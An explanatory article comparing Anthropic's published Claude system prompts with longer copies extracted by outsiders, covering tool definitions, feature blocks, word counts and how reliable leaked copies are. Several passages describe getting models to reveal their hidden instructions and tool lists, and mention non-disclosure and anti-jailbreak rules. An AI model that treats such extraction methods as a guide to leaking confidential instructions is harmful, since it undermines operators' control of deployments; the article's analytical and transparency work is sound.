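# Tool and Feature Instructions Missing from Anthropic's Published Claude System Prompts

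## What Anthropic publishes and how a Claude.ai prompt is put together

Claude is a family of large language models built by the AI company Anthropic. When someone starts a chat in Anthropic's consumer apps (the Claude.ai website and the phone and desktop apps), the model reads a system prompt before the user's first message. The system prompt is a long text in which the developer tells the model how to behave. Since August 2024, Anthropic has published the core of this prompt for each model in its documentation. The published text leaves out most of the instructions for tools and optional features. Copies that outsiders have extracted from the apps suggest that the missing text is several times longer than the published part.

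A case from September 2026 shows the gap between the published prompts and the instructions Claude receives. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was comparing the published prompts of Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The older prompt mentioned end_conversation, a tool Claude can use to close a chat, but the newer one did not. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports that he asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, and that Claude described when it may use it and what it must do first. Claude also said the rules came from a series of blocks that follow the core prompt and depend on which features are switched on in the session.

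That is a language model's report on its own input, and models do make such things up. Willison gives no confirmation from Anthropic. But a description of the tool had to exist somewhere, even if Claude got the details wrong, because Anthropic had named the tool in the Fable 5 prompt and a model can hardly use a tool that nobody has described to it.

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a weather lookup. The model requests it by writing a call in a fixed format, and the software around the model runs the function and returns the result. A tool definition is the tool's name, description and list of parameters, which the model needs to write the call. A feature block is a passage of instructions that Anthropic adds when a feature such as web search or memory is on. The API (application programming interface) lets programmers send text to Claude from their own software,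 without going through the consumer app.

### The archive of published prompts

*Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) recorded the first batch of system prompts Anthropic published on 26 August 2024. The batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with each prompt dated 12 July 2024, and Anthropic promised to keep the page up to date. Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, had already explained the company's system prompt in detail in March 2024.

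Anthropic first published all the prompts on a single page. An older copy of its *System prompts* page contains the Haiku 4.5 prompt, under a note that bold type marks changes between versions. By 2 September 2026, when Willison noticed the change, Anthropic had split the page into an index and a separate page for each model. Each page is also available as Markdown, which makes it easy to compare two prompts with a program. Willison keeps a public collection of such comparisons covering every prompt on record.

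The archive makes changes to the core text easy to find. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of one model's page (the prompt itself is in English), has three dated entries. Between 24 July and 30 October 2026, Anthropic added guidance on doses of children's medicine and a paragraph against mannered prose. On 9 November, it added rules for helping people decide how to vote. The archive does not show changes to unpublished blocks.

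The archive also covers only the consumer chat apps. Willison regrets that Anthropic leaves out Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and Claude Cowork, its desktop app for office work. According to every version of the index page, updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. Programmers who use the API supply their own system prompt or none.

Anthropic became more candid about what the archive contains in the autumn of 2026, probably between 27 October and 29 November. In the 27 October copy of *System prompts*, Anthropic describes the contents simply as the core system prompts of the apps. In the 29 November copy, it says that for current models the pages give one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish.

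Readers of the earlier wording could suppose that the core text was constant and that the app only added to it. Under the newer wording, a user who turns on web search gets a different core text. The word "some" means that even a chat without web search may run on an unpublished version. Anthropic does not explain what determines the version in that case.

The prompts themselves fit this account. In the Opus 5 entry of 9 November, Anthropic tells Claude to suggest that the user enable web search, which would be odd if it were already on. Anthropic is not entirely consistent, since the guidance on children's medicine in the same entry covers chats with and without web search. In the published prompt for Fable 5.1, which also appears in the Korean edition of the page, *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), Anthropic states that Claude has no access to documentation and instructs it to send product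 questions to the support site. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* sets unverified copies of two earlier prompts side by side. In those copies, Claude must search Anthropic's documentation for such questions and answer from what it finds. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but one would expect this difference if the copies came from chats with web search on.

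The Opus 5 entry of 9 November contains no tool definitions. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes rules for how Claude behaves around tools, but not the tools' definitions. After its last tool call in a turn, Claude must state the answer in one or two sentences, and a bare "Done." does not count as a reply. During a long run of calls, it may give the user brief updates.

Both prompts are evidence only about their own models. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and each could differ in detail. The statement about unpublished versions, however, is about current models in general.

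### From the core text to the user's message

Anthropic does not explain on its index page how the app assembles a full prompt. The sequence below is based on the published prompts, Anthropic's API documentation, and copies of prompts posted by users. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

The app begins with the core text for the model in use, which is usually but not always the model the user picked. According to the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic redirects some queries on sensitive topics from the Fable models to Opus 5, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. The prompt includes a passage to help Claude explain this to a confused user. Other instructions may come before the core text. *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), a user's unverified copy of the Fable 5 prompt as of 9 June, opens with a ban on voice-note blocks, followed by the core text. The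 published prompt for Fable 5.1 has no such opening line.

The feature blocks come next. The best outline of them is *Tag Structure*, an unverified page by a user that lists the labelled sections of a Claude prompt in order but does not name the model. It lists a large section on Claude's general behaviour first, then a short one on tone. Separate sections follow on memory, ending conversations, and storage for artifacts, which are documents, drawings or small programs that Claude produces in a panel beside the chat. After those comes a large section on working with files and code. The published Opus 5 prompt contains only a large section on behaviour and a short one on tone, so it seems to end where the feature blocks would begin.

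The same outline supports Anthropic's remark about different versions of the core. Its behaviour section has three parts with no counterpart in the Opus 5 entry of 9 November. Judging by their names, they seem to cover searching first, answering without citing the system prompt, and discovering tools. If the outline is right, some of the missing text belongs inside the core, so pasting blocks onto the end cannot recover all of it.

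Claude gave Willison an inventory similar to the outline: rules for ending a conversation, notes on memory, tools for past chats, guidelines for web search and citation, and instructions for artifacts and files. The similarity is some evidence that the outline is accurate, but the two accounts may not be independent, since Claude could have written the outline too when a user asked. Their order also differs slightly, with the rules for ending a conversation coming before the notes on memory in Claude's inventory and after them in the outline.

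The blocks in a chat's prompt depend on its settings. In the published prompts, Anthropic names six features that a user can switch on and off: web search, deep research, code execution and file creation, artifacts, search of past chats, and memory generated from chat history. If each could be set independently, these six alone would allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Some switches surely depend on others, so the real number is lower, but there is still no reason to expect a single full prompt for a given model.

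Tool definitions form the next layer. In an API request, they have their own field, separate from the system prompt. Anthropic treats both fields as part of the fixed beginning of a conversation, so with some recent models, a programmer who edits either one and then sends back the model's earlier reasoning gets an error. It is less certain that the consumer app builds its requests the same way. The user's copy of the Fable 5 prompt summarises about twenty tool definitions and presents them as part of what Claude reads, but it does not show whether they come before or after the instructions.

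Users also add text to the prompt when they save standing preferences on tone, formatting and the use of features, choose a writing style, or let Claude build up memories from earlier chats. Two people using the same model with the same features switched on can therefore give Claude quite different prompts. The preferences are clearly stored as text, because according to the release notes, Anthropic has let administrators of large organisations retrieve what each member saved under "Instructions for Claude" since 15 October 2026. The published material does not specify exactly where the user's text goes in the prompt, although the outline puts the section on memory straight after the one on tone.

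The date's position in the prompt has changed. In the Haiku 4.5 prompt, Anthropic put it near the top, right after the sentence introducing Claude. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, it comes a few lines before the end. Willison thinks the late position makes sense because of caching. When many requests begin with exactly the same text, the server can process that text once and reuse the result, but only up to the first difference. If the date is near the top, little of the prompt can be reused after the date changes. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges API customers $0.10 per million tokens for cached text, one twentieth of the normal input price. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.) However, if the feature blocks follow the core text, they also follow the date. Caching would then explain the date's position within the core, but the server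 still couldn't reuse the feature blocks after the date changes.

The user's message comes last, and Anthropic may add text to this too, so the prompt can keep growing after the chat has started. The Opus 5 prompt lists six reminders or warnings that Anthropic may send when a classifier (a program that watches for certain kinds of content) fires or some other condition is met. They cover images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property, long conversations and a general "system" category. Anthropic attaches the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message. The entry gives the names of these reminders but none of their wording.

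### How a tool definition becomes text

A tool definition gives the software the format of a valid call and gives the model guidance on when to make one. Programmers usually write the format as a JSON schema, a standard notation for describing data. Mintlify's *What are system prompts*, an unofficial overview of several companies' prompts, prints the end of one such schema, in which the number of search results is a whole number from 1 to 30, with a default of 10. The complete definition below is built around that parameter, and everything else in it is made up for illustration.

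```json
{
  "name": "find_pages",
  "description": "Search the web. Use this for facts that may have changed recently. Do not use it for arithmetic.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {"type": "string"},
      "num_results": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 30,
        "default": 10
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
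  }
}
```

The model reads these lines as text, much as it reads the rest of the prompt. If a user asks who won yesterday's election, the model uses the description to determine that it should search, and the schema to write the call, which must include a query and may include a number. The software checks the call, runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model then writes its answer.

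The description matters most for behaviour. In the example, it tells the model when to use the tool and when not to, and a developer could add many more instructions, such as what to refuse, how to present the results, and whether to ask the user first. These instructions can steer the model just as those in the core text can, so a reader who ignores tool definitions will miss part of what Anthropic tells Claude to do.

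Outsiders can get Claude's tool definitions because Claude can read them. In April 2026, Willison asked Claude Opus 4.7 to list all its tools with exact copies of the descriptions and parameters, and Claude produced a list. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) calls the tool descriptions "arguably an even more important piece of documentation" than the published prompt for anyone who wants to get the most out of the chat app.

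### Deferred tools and the list of April 2026

Every tool definition adds tokens to the prompt, even if the tool is never used. A developer with many tools can defer some of them by leaving their definitions out at the start and giving the model a search tool to find them. When a task requires a calendar, for example, the model searches for one. If there is a match, the software loads the definition, and the model can then call the calendar like any other tool.

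Claude's chat app seems to have worked this way since at least Opus 4.7. Willison found the evidence in the published prompt, where Anthropic tells Claude to call a tool named tool_search before concluding that it lacks a capability, such as access to the user's location, files or past conversations. Claude may say it has no access only if the search finds nothing. Anthropic did not publish this tool's definition either.

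The 23 tools that Opus 4.7 listed for Willison appear below. The grouping is by what the names suggest.

| Apparent purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Web and live information | web_search, web_fetch, image_search, places_search, weather_fetch, fetch_sports_data |
| Files and code | bash_tool, create_file, str_replace, view, present_files |
| Display and input in the chat | places_map_display_v0, recipe_display_v0, message_compose_v1, ask_user_input_v0, visualize:read_me, visualize:show_widget |
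| Earlier conversations | conversation_search, recent_chats |
| Finding further tools and apps | tool_search, search_mcp_registry, suggest_connectors, recommend_claude_apps |

The list is much more varied than the published prompt suggests. Nothing in the Opus 5 entry, for example, points to separate tools for recipes and sports results. But the list records one session on one account, and Claude may have left things out. A deferred tool could easily be missing, since Claude would not yet have had its definition to copy. The list also lacks end_conversation, which Anthropic mentioned in the Fable 5 prompt and Fable 5.1 later described. Opus 4.7 may not have had that tool in the session, or may have omitted it from the list.

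Willison believed that the tools had not changed since Opus 4.6, but he could not confirm this because no archive of tool definitions exists. He could, however, print the exact differences between versions of the core prompt.

Loading definitions late also makes it harder to identify a single prompt for a conversation. Since 22 September 2026, Anthropic has let API customers test adding a complete new tool definition mid-conversation without disturbing the cached text before it. Anthropic does not say in that announcement whether its own chat app does the same. If it does, a copy of the prompt from the first turn may lack tools that Claude has by the tenth.

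### Other publishers, and the missing reason

In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. This may give Anthropic too much credit, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made prompts for its Grok models public. Mintlify's overview quotes some of Grok's safety instructions, including one to refuse jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its rules) with a short answer. The overview also contains the schema fragment above, but that doesn't prove that xAI publishes its tool definitions. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT, Willison tried several ways of getting the model to reveal its instructions. He got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably the real prompt. He thinks OpenAI has mostly stopped trying to prevent this, but the company still gives readers no official text to check their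 copies against.

On the page where it acknowledges the unpublished versions, Anthropic doesn't say why it leaves them out or why it omits the tool text. The reason may be practical, since there are too many combinations of features for a single full prompt, and one sample version is easier to maintain. But that would justify only the lack of a complete prompt for every combination. Anthropic could still publish each feature block and tool definition once, with a note on when it applies, and let readers put them together.

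## How large the unpublished part is and how reliable the extracted copies are

Outsiders counted the words in extracted Claude prompts well before anyone systematically compared them with the published ones. A copy that circulated in early May 2025 had 16,739 words, compared with 2,218 in the prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini, which ChatGPT offered at the time. The Claude copy described 14 tools. Nearly 80% of its text was about tools, and the description of a Google Drive search tool alone took up more than 1,700 words.

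Claude 4 came out later that month. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) read a copy of its prompt posted by Pliny, a pseudonymous collector. The copy began with the text Anthropic had published and continued with instructions for search, artifacts and writing styles that Anthropic had not published. Willison counted 6,471 tokens in the search instructions using Anthropic's token-counting service.

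### Five published prompts and their extracted counterparts

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compares the full prompt with the published one across five Claude models, whereas counts of single copies only give a sense of scale. The comparison is part of a larger study, which merged four public collections of system prompts into a corpus of 407 files from 62 vendors, gathered between 17 June and 11 July 2026. Only 31 of the files are official, all from Anthropic's release notes. Outsiders extracted or reconstructed the other 376.

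Patsakis and colleagues wrote a simple program, which they call a block classifier, to categorise the text of the prompts. It splits each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and assigns each block to whichever of eight categories has the best-matching keywords. Tools and protocols accounted for 58.0% of the words in the whole corpus, formatting and style for 12.4%, memory and context for 7.4%, and safety policy for 5.4%. The remaining words went to identity, legal matters, defences against hostile instructions, and a catch-all category. The researchers conclude that a system prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values.

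For five Claude models, the corpus contains both the published core prompt and an extracted copy. The last column of the table was calculated by subtraction, and the other columns come from the study.

| Model | Published words | Extracted words | Ratio | Containment | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 6.5 | 88% | 14,824 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 5.0 | 86% | 11,371 |
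| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 5.8 | 76% | 17,499 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 7.4 | 94% | 21,440 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 8.1 | 38% | 20,543 |
| Mean | 3,080 | 20,215 | 6.6 | 76% | 17,135 |

The published prompt makes up only 12% to 20% of an extracted copy, even if the copy includes every word of it. The average Claude copy is also about three and a half times as long as the average of the 155 prompts for chat assistants in the corpus, which is 5,630 words.

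These word counts may be slightly low because they exclude files that contained only tool schemas and no instructions in ordinary language. Claude would have read those schemas too, but the counts don't include them if a collector stored them separately.

### From percentages to words

Safety policy makes up 34.5% of the words in the published prompts on average, but only 8.9% in the extracted ones. Text about tools and protocols rises from 17.1% to 57.2%. The extracted prompts still seem to contain more safety text than the published ones, because they are much longer. The estimates below multiply each average share by the average length.

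| Kind of text | Published | Extracted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | about 1,060 words | about 1,800 words | +740 |
| Tools and protocols | about 530 words | about 11,600 words | +11,000 |
| Everything else | about 1,490 words | about 6,850 words | +5,400 |

These figures are rough because Patsakis and colleagues give the shares only as averages over the five pairs. Multiplying the average share by the average length gives the wrong average word count if longer copies tend to have smaller shares. The percentages also cover only the words that the classifier sorted.

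The classifier also makes mistakes. The researchers checked 48 blocks, six from each category, and found that 35 of them (73%) were in the right category. Tool text is far more common than most other categories, but only four of its six blocks were classified correctly. Weighting each category by its share of the corpus's words lowers the overall rate to about 65%. The check was automatic and based on keywords, so it could have repeated some of the classifier's errors.

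The finding that tool text has grown holds despite these uncertainties. With four of six blocks correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 90%. Even at 30%, an average extracted copy would contain some 3,500 words about tools, more than six times the 530 in an average published prompt. Two other kinds of evidence support the finding. The share of nearly 80% in the May 2025 copy came from a person reading the text. Patsakis and colleagues also ran a standard readability program over the corpus and found that difficult words made up about 30% of short prompts but 15% of the longest. They take this to mean that the added length is mostly repetitive tool text in plain vocabulary.

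The growth in safety text is much less certain. The extra 740 words are less than 4% of an average copy, and a program that misplaces a quarter of its blocks could easily create or hide a difference of that size. Other features of the method probably make the safety share too low. A paragraph that serves several purposes is counted only under its main one, so a safety rule in the middle of a search instruction is counted as tool text. Copyright rules have their own category, although they are one of the main reasons Claude turns down requests about search results. When the researchers sorted lines about refusing by reason, 1,998 of about 2,530 matched none of their keyword lists. The 8.9% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the prompt affects what Claude refuses.

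The study also found 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as CRITICAL or NEVER. Of these, 639 concern the use of tools and 56 concern harmful content, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Both categories are small parts of the total, and the counts cover the whole corpus, including coding agents and app builders, so the ratio isn't a measurement of Claude's chat prompt.

Models read tokens rather than words, and the number of tokens per word depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, pasted the published prompt for Opus 4.7 into his counting tool and got 5,039 tokens with the Opus 4.6 tokenizer and 7,335 with the new Opus 4.7 tokenizer. By the study's count, the same prompt has 3,678 words, which gives about 1.37 tokens per word for the older tokenizer and 1.99 for the newer one.

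At those rates, the extracted copy for Opus 4.6 comes to about 19,400 tokens and the one for Opus 4.7 to about 42,200. The number of words rose by half from one copy to the next, while the number of tokens more than doubled. Both estimates are probably low, because tool definitions contain many brackets, quotation marks and underscores, which add tokens but not words. Converted at the same rates, Willison's 2025 count for the Claude 4 search instructions would come to about 4,700 words, which is longer than any of the five published prompts in the table.

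### What containment can confirm

All these figures depend on the extracted copies being genuine. Patsakis and colleagues test this by measuring containment, the share of the published prompt's five-word sequences that appear verbatim in the extracted copy.

Suppose the whole published prompt were "Claude gives short answers to simple questions." It has three five-word sequences, starting at "Claude", "gives" and "short". If a copy had "easy" instead of "simple", only the first sequence would match, and containment would be one third, although six of the seven words are right. If another copy repeated the sentence exactly and then added ten thousand invented words, containment would be 100%.

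The measure therefore magnifies small errors in the published part and does not cover anything outside it. In a long text, one changed word breaks five sequences. The Opus 4.8 copy lacks 6% of the published sequences, or about 200. Forty scattered one-word changes could cause that, and so could a single missing passage of about 200 words. For Opus 4.7, where containment is 76%, it would take around 175 scattered changes or a missing passage of nearly 900 words. The percentage alone does not show whether a copy has many small errors or is accurate but missing a passage.

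A perfect copy could also score below 100%, because Anthropic publishes a version of the core for chats without web search, and copies this long presumably come from chats with search on. Anthropic's remark about unpublished versions covers only current models, so it may not apply to all five pairs. Still, it means nobody can treat the missing 6% to 24% in the four better pairs as an error rate.

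Containment for Sonnet 4.6 is only 38%, so about 1,780 of its published sequences are missing from the copy, far too many to be explained by a few slips. The copy may be a paraphrase, or it may come from a different revision of the prompt or from a chat with a very different core. The corpus contains at least two files for this model, one labelled "raw", and comparing each with the published text would show whether the problem lies in one file. Patsakis and colleagues write that they flag this pair rather than aggregate it, but their average containment of 76% includes it and would be 86% without it.

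The size estimate depends little on whether the Sonnet 4.6 copy is reliable, even though that copy also has the highest ratio of extracted to published words. The other four copies are still 6.2 times as long as their published counterparts.

High containment is some indirect evidence that the rest of a copy is accurate. If Claude reproduced 3,000 words of the core almost exactly, it could plausibly have reproduced the 17,000 words around it about as accurately. But a collector could have pasted in the core from Anthropic's website. One of the four collections in the study stores Anthropic's official prompts alongside extracted ones, so its maintainer had the official text. There's no sign that he pasted it in, and a pasted core would normally score higher than 76%, but containment can't rule it out.

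Containment also can't establish which model a copy came from. Willison compared the published prompts of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and found that they differed only in the information about the model and a single full stop. A copy from one of these models mislabeled as the other would therefore pass the test almost as well as a correctly labeled one.

The unpublished part would still be several times longer than the published prompt even if the extracted copies contained many errors. If half of the extra words were invented, duplicated or never sent to Claude, an average chat would still include about 8,600 unpublished words, nearly three times the length of the published prompt. The ratio of 6.6 would change with such errors, however, and there is no reason to treat it as a constant.

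### One account and one session

Even a word-perfect copy records only what Claude received in one chat on one account. In the May 2025 copy, the description of the Google Drive search tool made up about a tenth of the text. If Anthropic included that description only for users who had connected Google Drive, an accurate copy from a user who hadn't would be about 10% shorter.

It is mostly unknown which features were turned on for the five extracted copies in the study. The longest copy has 75% more words than the shortest, while the longest published prompt has only 37% more than the shortest. Differences between the models may explain some of this, but differences between accounts could also explain much of it. Copies can also be too short, since they may lack the definitions of deferred tools.

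Claude Code's prompt is missing from Anthropic's archive, but the extracted copy is more reliable because no model had to reproduce it. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of coding agents' prompts, took the text directly from the software package that Anthropic distributes to users. It had 1,490 lines and about 78,000 characters, which anyone with the same version of the package can check.

*Arbiter* still had to account for settings that change the prompt. Google's Gemini CLI, a similar tool, assembles its prompt from parts while it runs, depending on which features are on. The researchers wrote a program to assemble the prompt with as many features as possible switched on, which produced 245 lines. That is a reasonable choice, but it gives a maximum, and an ordinary user's session may contain less. For Claude.ai, outsiders have neither the parts nor the code that combines them, so they can't calculate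 even the maximum.

### Agreement between copies and changes between versions

A text is unlikely to be made up if several people obtained it independently, but 341 of the 407 files in the corpus have no near-duplicate in another collection. The other 66 files form 29 groups, so the corpus contains 370 distinct documents.

A file without a duplicate may well be accurate, because the test for a duplicate is demanding. Patsakis and colleagues divide the number of five-word sequences that two files share by the number that occur in either file, and they require a result of at least 0.85. If one faithful copy has 14,000 words and another has the same 14,000 words plus a search block of 4,700, the result is only about 0.75. They would count as two unconfirmed documents even though they agree wherever they overlap.

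The researchers treat agreement between collections as evidence that a copy is faithful, but collectors can take files from one another and would then copy any mistakes too. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the copies differ in ways one would expect from separate accounts, such as the date or the connected apps.

News reports give different line counts for the Fable 5 prompt, which aren't enough to tell whether the copies contain the same text. Sankrityayan (2026), in *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, describes a "near-complete" copy of 3,826 lines, while AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* puts the prompt at 1,585 lines. Patsakis and colleagues give its length as 17,501 words, which would average fewer than five words per line in the first copy and about eleven in the second. Both averages are possible, so the copies could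 be the same text with different line breaks, or one could be more than twice as long as the other.

As another test, Patsakis and colleagues compared each model's prompt with the next and counted all words added or removed. In Anthropic's official prompts, the average was 1,319 words per step for Sonnet and 1,424 for Opus. In a series of extracted Claude prompts from a single collection, it was 15,049, more than ten times as much. The researchers regard the official series as a record of how the prompts evolved, and the extracted series as evidence that the copies themselves are unstable.

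Length explains much of that gap. If extracted copies are 6.6 times as long as published prompts, they should show 6.6 times as many changed words even when they change at the same rate. That leaves a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7 unexplained. The correction is rough because the series go back further than the five pairs, but the extracted copies are clearly less unstable than "ten times" suggests. Some of the remaining difference may also reflect real edits, if Anthropic revises its tool instructions more often than its core text.

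The largest change, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, is still troubling. The extracted text gained 16,946 words and lost 9,959. The net gain of 6,987 words exactly matches the difference between the two models' copies in the table of pairs, so both analyses very probably used the same two files. About 70% of the Opus 4.6 copy is therefore either missing from the Opus 4.7 copy or in a different place, yet Willison believed that Claude's list of tools had not changed between these models.

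This could be because Anthropic rewrote the instructions for the same tools, because the two accounts had different features on, or because the collector captured the text in a different form. Moved passages may also account for some of the total, because a comparison that follows word order usually counts a moved paragraph once as removed and once as added. The files don't show which explanation is right, so the step is not a reliable record of what Anthropic changed in April 2026.

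Some changes in extracted copies look like deliberate edits. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared copies for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In an unpublished passage on search, a paragraph with specific numbers of tool calls shrank to one sentence telling Claude to use as many as it needs and no more. In another unpublished passage, the definition of financial details became longer and more precise. A model making up text would be unlikely to produce such orderly revisions of the same passages.

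### Asking Claude about its own prompt

Extracted copies of chat prompts generally depend on a model's output at some point. Anyone can ask Claude what its instructions contain, but it may refuse. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to see how the system prompts of several chat apps begin. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed discomfort about sharing private instructions from Anthropic, and Gemini at first repeated the researchers' own message. The researchers eventually got text from Gemini that they called an approximation of the full prompt.

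A refusal doesn't reveal much about what the prompt contains, because it may come from the model's training or from an instruction. Patsakis and colleagues found non-disclosure rules in Anthropic's prompts, and the Claude 4 copy that Willison read includes an instruction not to mention the writing-style instructions unless they are directly relevant. An answer may therefore be incomplete because Claude is following its prompt correctly.

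Invented text is a bigger problem because it can look identical to real prompt text. A model can copy text from its input quite accurately, but if it loses track of its position, it can continue with new text in the same style. It may also reproduce genuine text from the wrong prompt. Copies of older Claude prompts have been on the web since at least May 2025, so a newer model may have been trained on them. Willison says Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, and copies of the Fable 5 prompt were already circulating that month. When asked for its instructions, Fable 5.1 could in principle mix in passages it learned from the Fable 5 prompt.

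Repeating the request in a new chat helps detect random invention, since made-up wording tends to vary while text in the prompt stays the same. It doesn't help when the model omits the same passage every time or recites the same old text from training. A description is also weaker evidence than a quotation. Fable 5.1's answer to Willison about which blocks followed its core prompt was a list of topics, with no wording to compare with another copy.

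A prompt's content can also affect what a model says about that prompt. Willison's collection includes automatic summaries of the changes between published prompts. He has an OpenAI model write them, partly because of cost but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise instructions that may be influencing its opinions at the same time.

### Checks an outsider can make

Breunig's article quotes a sentence from the extracted Fable 5.1 copy in which Anthropic tells Claude to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly" and explains why. Willison quotes the same sentence from Anthropic's published prompt, and all 34 words are identical. Both versions also lack an older paragraph that told Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it. This second match is more interesting, because a model reciting its predecessor's prompt from memory would probably have kept that paragraph.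 Still, Breunig used the collection that also stores the official prompts, so someone could have pasted the core in.

Dates can rule out the possibility that the core was copied from Anthropic's published page. According to AlphaSignal, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Pliny posted what he described as its full prompt within about a day. If Anthropic's page for the model went online after that, he could not have copied the core from it, and a close match between the two would be strong evidence that his copy is real. The date printed above a prompt doesn't establish when the page went online, since Anthropic published its first batch about six weeks after the date printed on it. The study doesn't settle the question for Fable 5 either, because its archive of official prompts runs from July 2024 to 28 May 2026 and so ends before the model's release.

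The most useful way to check an unpublished passage is to compare copies from different accounts one block at a time. If two copies have identical memory instructions but only one includes Google Drive, the match makes the memory instructions more credible, and the obvious explanation for the difference is that the accounts had different tools enabled. Comparing whole files would obscure this. Some old details do recur across copies. For example, a ban on voice-note blocks appears in both the Claude 4 copy of May 2025 and the user's copy of the Fable 5 prompt from June 2026, though that user may have known the earlier text.

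Another way to check an unusual instruction in a copy is to give Claude a request to which it should apply. Willison did this with a published example, in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declined to draw Sonic, using almost exactly the example's wording, and offered the same skateboarding axolotl instead. A response that specific would be good evidence for an unpublished passage too. Claude might follow a more ordinary instruction because of its training, even if the instruction were not in the prompt, so the test needs a comparison without the prompt. When Willison asked Claude 4 through the API what model it was, it could not give the specific details that the published prompt supplies in the app.

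Readers can also compare an extracted copy with the product, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the copy is false. The Claude 4 copy lists the software libraries that artifacts can use and rules out all others. Willison knew from his own artifacts that Pyodide, which runs Python in a web browser, also worked. Most likely, the copy was accurate and Anthropic's instructions were wrong.

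## Web search instructions and what they make Claude decline, quote and look up

When a user turns on web search, Anthropic adds a long block of instructions to Claude's prompt. Extracted copies contain rules on when Claude should search, how much it may quote, which sources it must avoid and how it should mark citations. Some of these rules apply to every answer in the chat, even if Claude never searches.

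GitHub user gsans (2026) gives an unusually full copy of the block in *Mythos system prompt*, from a Fable 5 prompt dated 9 June 2026. In this copy, the web search tool's description is just "Search the web", and its only parameter is the query. Anthropic put nearly all the guidance in the feature block, so anyone who rebuilt the tool from its definition would miss it.

The copy from gsans is missing a long passage on child safety that appears in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of the page with the published prompt for the same model. The Fable 5 copy in *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* has the passage and also seems to come from a chat with search on, so turning on search probably doesn't remove it. Claude may have skipped the passage when reproducing the prompt, or someone may have cut it. The copy from gsans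 also shortens a passage about Anthropic's reminders, so its exact wording isn't reliable everywhere.

### When Claude should search

Claude once needed the user's approval to search. Breunig (2025) compared the prompts of successive Claude versions in June 2025 and noticed that this requirement was gone. He thought Anthropic might have become more confident in the tool, but guessed the main reason was that more people were using Claude to look things up.

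The copy of the Claude 4 instructions that Willison read in May 2025 still had Claude rely on its own knowledge first, but search immediately for time-sensitive topics. If it wasn't clear whether a search was necessary, Claude was to answer the question and offer to search.

Anthropic also sorted requests into categories. The "never search" category included simple coding help, explanations of concepts such as special relativity, dates of old events, and small talk. Willison's list also includes a request for the latest news, which contradicts the rule about time-sensitive topics. Either Anthropic made a mistake or the copy contains one.

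The research category called for the most tool calls, from 2 to 20 per request. Claude was to make 2 to 4 calls for a simple comparison, 5 to 9 for an analysis of several sources, and 10 or more for a report or a detailed strategy. Any request that needed both the web and the user's own files or messages required at least 3. Anthropic recommended 15 to 20 calls for one example, a question about the revenue of the companies in the NASDAQ 100 index and how the user's own company compares.

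Terms such as "deep dive", "comprehensive" or "analyze" in a complex request raised the minimum to five calls. Changing one word of a question could therefore lead to a quite different amount of research. Someone who knew only the published prompt would probably conclude that Claude had learned this behavior in training.

By April 2026, Anthropic was telling Claude to trust its memory much less. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an annotated comparison of two unverified copies, shows a section named search_first at the top of the instructions on Claude's behaviour. Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. The section's examples are a product's price and a country's leader. The section is in the Opus 4.7 copy of 17 April but not in the Sonnet 4.6 copy of 20 March. Since these are different models, Anthropic may have written the rule specifically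 for Opus 4.7.

The Opus 4.8 copy in the side-by-side comparison with Fable 5 has the same section, plus a rule that Claude must not end an answer by offering to look up something the user has already asked for. A year earlier, Anthropic had told Claude to make such offers in unclear cases.

Neither Fable 5 copy contains search_first, but similar rules appear elsewhere in the prompt. In the copy from gsans, Claude must search to check who holds a position or whether a policy still applies. It should search for what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has done lately, but not for "Who is Dario Amodei". It doesn't need to search for questions about dead people such as George Washington, because their status won't have changed.

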